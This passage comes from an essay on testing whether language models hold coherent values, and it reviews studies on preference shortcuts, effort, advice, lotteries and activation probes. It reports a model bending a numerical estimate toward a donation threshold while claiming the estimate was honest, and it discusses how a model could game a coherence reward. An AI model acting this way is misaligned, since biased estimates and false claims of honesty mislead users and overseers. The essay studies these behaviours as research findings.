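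The length test suggests that a preference for longer descriptions replaced it. When the content is the same, the trained model almost always picks the longer description and rarely declares a tie, so the preference has carried over to a format that no longer forces a choice. The simplest explanation is a lexicographic rule that ranks programmes by lives saved and breaks ties by length. To check this, the researcher could count how often the model picked the longer description in the 50 pain pairs. If it did so in nearly all of them, the rule would explain those choices too.

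Without testing the original model too, the researcher could not tell whether the trained model's indifference to pain came from the training or was already there. The audit also covers only the attributes the researcher varied, so it would not show whether the model had stopped responding to cost or to the patients' consent.

### Which tests to keep out of training

A developer who finds a shortcut will want to train it away, but a test loses much of its value once the model has trained on it. For example, after the judge in the REPAIR experiments trained on negated questions, its better score on them was no longer a sign that it understood the texts more deeply.

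Order swaps and paraphrases are good candidates for training. A model should always pass them, and teaching it to do so does little harm even if the lesson is narrow. The developer should reserve the tests in which the answer ought to change:

- improvements in attributes that the training pairs never varied
- new outcomes, with a predicted place for each
- larger amounts of something harmful
- permission to declare a tie
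- prices or ratings in place of choices

Holding back a whole type of test is safer than holding back a sample of its questions. If a model trains on 90 value ladders, a good result on another ten may show only that it has learned to recognise ladders.

This matters in practice because *Incoherent Values?* proposes that its framework could supply a reward for training more coherent models. If the reward were only for monotone curves, a model could easily earn it by ignoring the tiers and always choosing the fixed alternative. Adding a reward for choosing the better version within a ladder would block that shortcut. The developer would then need a different test to check whether the model's values had become more coherent in general.

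Besides penalising contradictions between paraphrases, Andrews suggests having a second model generate new problems based on where the first had previously contradicted itself. Nobody seems to have tried this combination on the shortcuts discussed here, but their definitions indicate how each would fare:

- Always choosing "A" would fail if the paraphrases also changed the order of the options, unless the developer averaged over both orders and ignored ties.
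- Alphabetical order would fail on the paraphrases alone.
- A memorised ranking would fail on new outcomes, unless the model fell back on some other consistent rule.
- Choosing the largest number would survive until the second model added irrelevant numbers or changed the units.
- Ranking by tone would survive until the second model varied the tone.
- Ranking by a single real attribute would survive everything, provided that the model also broke ties consistently.
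- Spending half the budget on each good would survive everything, because no set of prices can make it contradict itself.

Searching for contradictions could even favour the cruder rules. A model that ignores small differences, like Tversky's employer, produces so few cycles that random testing would seldom penalise it. A second model searching for contradictions would find the rare triples that produce cycles and return to them, but it would find none in a model that considered only lives saved.

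## Evidence from other behaviour and from inside the model

A model might pass every test of its choices and still not follow the same preferences when it writes an essay or advises a user. Researchers have therefore checked whether a model's stated preferences predict its behaviour in other tasks, and some have also looked for the preferences in its internal activity.

### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

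People usually work harder for goals they care about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether language models do the same. They first measured the preferences of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, in four domains. In three domains, each option saved a number of lives, and the options differed in the religion, nationality or animal species of those saved. In the fourth, the options were policy proposals. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of choices on held-out pairs, and at least 88.9% for every model in every domain.

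The models then wrote persuasive essays, grant abstracts, analyses of technical incidents, and translations from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won, such as saving 60 giant pandas for the best essay on bike lanes. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

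If preferences worked as incentives, the texts written for preferred outcomes should have won clearly more often. Over 8,400 pairs, they won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt:

| First text written with | Second text written with | First text wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
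| Preferred outcome | The same good cause for every model | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Exhortation to try hard | No exhortation | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" role | "Skilled" role | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The exhortation told the models that the text was extremely important and that they should use as much care and effort as they could. Its success shows that the models could do better and that the judges could detect better work. Part of the improvement was length, which the judges tended to favour. The exhortation added 17 words to the average essay and 66 to the average incident analysis, whereas a preferred outcome added 0.3 and 1.6.

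The experiment could have missed a small effect. The judges declared a tie in 54% of the main comparisons, so each combination of model and task had only about 138 pairs with a winner. After the correction for testing 28 combinations, texts for preferred outcomes would have needed to win about 64% of those pairs for any one combination to show a clear effect. The combined result is more precise. Even at the top of its interval, texts for preferred outcomes would have won about 25% of all pairs, lost about 21% and tied in the rest.

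Larger differences in utility did not reliably produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The researchers also found no advantage on standard tests such as AIME 2024, a mathematics exam. This result adds little because, according to a post about the study, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a strongly worded appeal for effort didn't raise the AIME scores either.

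### Preferences without extra effort

A model may have preferences and still not vary its effort for rewards. A translator who cares about pandas need not translate better when a client promises to donate to panda conservation. Many people would think less of her if she did, since her other clients would be getting worse translations. A model trained to help every user might be even-handed in the same way.

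The exhortation result shows that the models were not already doing their best, which seems to count against this reply. But an exhortation is an instruction, and models are trained to follow instructions. A model could let the user's request set the standard for its work, and so work harder when the user asks for more but not when success would benefit someone else. It would then produce the pattern in the table whatever it preferred.

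The models might also have recognised the competition as fictional, as one reader objected in the comments on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*. The reply there was that harmful outcomes changed the quality of the texts even though the prompts were of the same kind, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion.

The harmful outcomes, which included research into bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, complicate the null result. The researchers chose them because developers had probably trained the models against them, not because of where each model ranked them. If the models would have ranked them last, then preferences did affect the quality of work at the bottom of the ranking. The post reports a similar sign in the main experiment. In the pairs with the widest utility gaps, the work was better for the preferred outcome, apparently because models did worse work for policies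 they ranked low. Alternatively, training to refuse harmful requests might degrade the text regardless of the ranking. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by adding outcomes that a model ranks equally low but that no developer would have trained it to refuse.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices should not be taken as evidence that preferences affect behaviour in other contexts. Their results support this for the quality of written work. The results don't show where the rankings came from, because an alphabetical ranking and a carefully weighed one could both have no effect on the quality of an essay.

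### Advice and refusals

Stated preferences predict a model's advice much better than they predict its effort. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five unnamed frontier models on 72 entities a user might donate to. They asked each model which entity it preferred in each of the 2,556 possible pairs, then asked in separate queries which one the user should donate to. The two rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. When the models divided a hypothetical $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the amounts also followed their preferences, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.91.

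This is a fairly easy test, because asking which entity deserves a donation is close to asking which one the model prefers. The prompt also called the decision subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. A memorised ranking of the 72 entities would pass, although an alphabetical one would not. The study also largely rules out alphabetical order, because when the researchers asked the models to rank the entities alphabetically, they did so almost perfectly, and the result did not correlate with their preferences.

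All five models refused to give donation advice more often when the question involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. This pattern is harder to explain by a rule that only picks between two options. But the preferences may not have caused the refusals. A controversial entity could receive both a low ranking and many refusals because developers trained the models to be careful with controversy.

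Preferences had little effect on accuracy. In one experiment, the user would win money for a named entity if the model answered reading-comprehension questions correctly. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the entity, though in one of them accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. Another model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks that required tools such as web search, no model showed a significant difference, but the researchers compared only ten entities per model and could have missed a small effect.

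Slama and colleagues offer two explanations. Training for helpfulness may override the preferences when a user needs a correct answer, in which case the preferences could still affect behaviour in more ambiguous situations. Or the preferences may be shallow associations from the training data, strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but too weak to change much else.

### When the answer is hard to check

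Some evidence from ambiguous situations favours the first explanation. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate was above a threshold or, in another version, below it. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that would trigger the donation. In one example, where the estimate had to be below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million spots and then kept revising its assumptions until it reached 36 million. In its summarised reasoning, the model repeatedly claimed that the estimate was honest.

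In that task, the researchers inferred the models' values from the bias itself, but in another experiment they measured preferences separately. They asked models to rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100 and then, in a new conversation, to choose randomly between two of them for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it chose each activity. When it could look up the current time as a source of random digits, the correlation fell to 0.53, partly because the model often decided what the digits meant after seeing them. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

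These preferences affected behaviour even though users had asked the models to ignore them, and they carried over from numerical ratings to choices. Low-rated activities tended to be divisive, risky or expensive, so the ratings seem to reflect several considerations. However, the models may have been choosing what they judged best for the users. Betley and colleagues found that a model's own ratings usually explained its choices better than its estimates of user welfare did, but the ratings and estimates were too closely related to rule out this explanation.

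In an exploratory experiment, they also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result. The results may differ because a completed transfer benefits the recipient directly, whereas a better essay only improves the chance of winning a competition.

### Open-ended choices and lotteries

Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, without listing the options. The largest models still named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, and this rate generally rose with model size.

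This result is more impressive the more options there are. With ten equally likely options, chance would give 10%. The test does rule out choosing by position, since there is no position to use. But a model could get a perfect score from fame alone, by naming the most famous painting in the fire question and preferring it in every pair. A checklist rule would also pass, since it always chooses as if it were maximising a utility function.

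Lotteries are more useful for exposing shortcuts. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare guaranteed outcomes with gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. An agent that maximises expected utility should value this gamble halfway between its utilities for $100 and for nothing. A model that always preferred the largest number would rate the gamble the same as a guaranteed $100, and one that ranked options alphabetically would place it by its first character. The average gap between a gamble's utility and the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes was smaller in larger models. The gap also shrank with model size for events with unstated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election. The utility of that event was close to the average of the utilities for individual candidates, weighted by their chances.

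The researchers also checked whether models value a situation for what it is likely to lead to. In each of 20 scenarios, they compared the utilities of two starting situations with those of two possible endings. In larger models, the utilities of the starting situations fitted the realistic chances of reaching each ending. When they substituted unrealistic chances, the fit disappeared. There is no reason to expect a ranking by description length to match realistic chances better than unrealistic ones, but a ranking by tone might, because promising situations and good endings both tend to have positive descriptions.

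Survey answers predict a model's behaviour better for some kinds of outcome than for others. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses preferences fitted to survey answers to predict models' choices in the final round of several games, when a player has no later moves to plan for. The predictions differed from the actual results most consistently for the model's own monetary payoff. For the partner's payoff and environmental outcomes, the difference varied by game and model.

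### Beliefs and costs in medical decisions

Researchers can also infer models' preferences from their decisions, without asking about preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a certain condition. They separately asked the models to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then looked for the penalties for a false positive, a false negative and a deferral that best explained each model's decisions, given its own probabilities.

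Suppose a false positive costs 1, a false negative 4 and a deferral 0.5. If the model puts the probability of illness at 30%, the expected costs are:

- 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing the illness
- 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for ruling it out
- 0.5 for deferring

The model should therefore defer. With these penalties, it should rule out the illness when its probability is below 12.5%, defer between 12.5% and 50%, and diagnose the illness above 50%.

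The table shows how often each model's decision matched the one with the lowest expected cost. The costs in the second column are the ones the model said it would use. For the other two columns, the researchers fitted the costs to the model's decisions.

| Model | Self-reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
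| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs explain the decisions much better than the models' own accounts do. The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because the researchers scored them on the same decisions they used to fit them. But with only three costs to adjust, overfitting is unlikely to explain gaps as large as 58 percentage points.

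A good fit can also come from a trivial rule. In some settings the models almost always deferred, and a near-zero penalty for deferring explains that behaviour very well. If a model deferred in 80% of cases, the rule "always defer" would match 80% of its decisions without using any information about the patient. Cases in which the model's decision changes with the probability of illness are more informative.

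Yamin and colleagues tested whether beliefs and costs behave like separate parts of a model's decisions. If they do, giving a model more accurate probabilities should change its decisions only through its beliefs. Predictions based on this assumption failed, with a correlation of −0.26 between predicted and actual improvements. The models acted as if deferring had become more costly when the prompt gave an explicit probability. Telling a model which costs to use worked better, with a correlation of 0.56, although the fitted costs sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

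These results suggest that the models trade off different errors, but that the trade-off depends on how the problem is presented. The researchers say their method describes only observable behaviour, not the mechanism behind it.

### Reading utilities from activations

To study the mechanism, researchers have to look inside the model. As a language model processes a description, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations, with a new list at each layer of the network. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to predict something from these numbers. To predict the utility of an outcome o, it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

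û(o) = w₁h₁(o) + w₂h₂(o) + … + w_d h_d(o) + b

Here h₁(o) to h_d(o) are the activations for the outcome, w₁ to w_d are the weights, b is a constant and û(o) is the predicted utility. Researchers leave the language model unchanged and adjust these weights until the predictions match its choices as closely as possible.

Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility, then used those estimates to predict choices between pairs of outcomes. Accuracy rose with model size, and in the larger models it approached that of the ordinary Thurstonian fit. They conclude that large models contain representations of utility. They report the accuracy of each model's best layer, which slightly overstates the result because one of many layers may do well on a test set by luck.

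A probe can succeed even if the model has no general way of valuing outcomes. Llama 3.1 (8B), for example, has 4,096 activations per layer, so a probe has 4,096 weights to adjust. With 500 outcomes, it could normally reproduce any set of scores exactly, including random ones. If the model's choices followed a memorised ranking, the probe could learn each outcome's place in it and perfectly predict held-out pairs of those same outcomes. Researchers can limit this by penalising large weights, but the clearest check is to test the probe on outcomes left out of its training.

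Held-out items would not expose a surface feature. A model that ranked outcomes by length would need to represent length somewhere, and a probe could read the length of a new description as easily as that of an old one. Suppose the researcher trains a probe on one set of outcomes and then checks whether it predicts the model's choices in two further tests:

| What the ranking depends on | New outcomes | Longer paraphrase of a familiar outcome |
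|---|---|---|
| Memorised positions | Probe fails | Predicted utility stays the same if the model recognises the outcome |
| Description length | Probe succeeds | Predicted utility changes |
| Lives saved only | Probe succeeds | Predicted utility stays the same |
| Integrated values | Probe succeeds | Predicted utility stays the same |

The last two rows are identical. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to vary attributes such as pain relief while keeping the number of lives constant, as in a choice-based test.

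A probe may also detect information that the model doesn't use. For example, if the model's choices mostly agree with popular opinion, a probe trained on those choices could be detecting what the model has learned about popular opinion from human text. The researcher could check this by testing the probe on outcomes where the model's choices differ from popular opinion.

### Changing the representation

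Researchers can test whether a model uses what a probe detects by altering the model's activations and watching its behaviour. For example, they might add numbers to the activations for "You receive a kayak" to raise the probe's predicted utility, then ask the model to choose between the kayak and a horse.

Under the Thurstonian formula, if the kayak's mean utility is 1 lower than the horse's and their variances sum to 1, the model chooses the kayak 16% of the time. If the researcher raises the kayak's mean utility by 2, the model should choose it 84% of the time. As a control, the researcher can make equally large changes in random directions, which should have much less effect. The researcher can also remove the direction that the probe reads, which should move the model's choices towards chance if the model relies on that direction alone.

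Such an experiment could show that the model uses the representation, but not what it represents. If the model ranks outcomes by the length of their descriptions, the change might make it treat the kayak's description as longer and so choose the kayak more often. Researchers would still need to reword the descriptions and intervene on particular considerations. They could look for one direction that represents lives saved and another that represents cost, then alter each separately. If the model weighs the two, an increase in lives saved should be able to compensate for an increase in cost. If it gives lives strict priority, changing the cost should matter only when the number of lives saved is equal.

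The same intervention should also affect other behaviour. If raising the utility of a charity changes the model's answers in a forced-choice survey but not its donation advice, the representation is probably part of a rule for answering surveys. If the advice, the refusals and the supposedly random picks all change too, the model is using one representation for all of them. That result would be better evidence than the correlations Slama and colleagues found, because it would rule out a common cause such as controversy.

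### If a rule governs everything, is it a value?

A philosopher might object that if a system followed one rule in everything it did, there would be no "real" values behind the rule to look for. Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. On this view, a model that saved as many lives as possible in its choices, its advice and its work would value saving lives, even if its internal mechanism were very simple.

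The objection is convincing for rules that govern everything a model does. A value can have strange or narrow content and still be a value. A model that favoured alphabetically earlier outcomes everywhere, and worked to bring them about, would have a bizarre value, but it would be odd to say that it had none. Likewise, if a model cares only about lives, the complaint should be that its values leave out pain and consent.

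However, few of these shortcuts would govern all of a model's behaviour. A habit of choosing option "A" doesn't determine how a model helps a user with a budget, and a memorised ranking doesn't cover new outcomes. Even in ordinary models, the rankings that researchers have measured predict donation advice well but barely predict accuracy on reading tests, and they don't detectably predict essay quality. A ranking can also change with the answer format. A high coherence score covers only one kind of behaviour, so the objection doesn't make it evidence of values.

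Coherent survey answers don't show which rule a model follows. A model that ranks programmes by lives saved and one that ranks them by description length may agree on every question in a survey if the programmes that save more lives have longer descriptions. The two models would behave differently elsewhere, but a developer has to decide whether to trust a model before seeing everything it will do. Probes and interventions can help predict behaviour in untested situations, so they are useful even to someone who accepts Dennett's view.

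Some philosophers argue that no amount of behaviour is enough. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that held conversations by looking up a stored reply to everything its partner might say. It would pass any conversational test of limited length, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own. A model with a stored answer to every possible choice would raise the same question about values. No real model could store so many answers, so the disagreement has little bearing on how researchers should test for memorised rankings.

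The objection leaves open whether anything matters to the system. Zhou and Ackerman argue that preferences with no effect on behaviour should not count as evidence of emotions or experiences. A rule that governed all of a model's behaviour would avoid that criticism, but it would not be enough to establish that the model has experiences. A thermostat follows one rule in everything it does, and few people believe that it has experiences.
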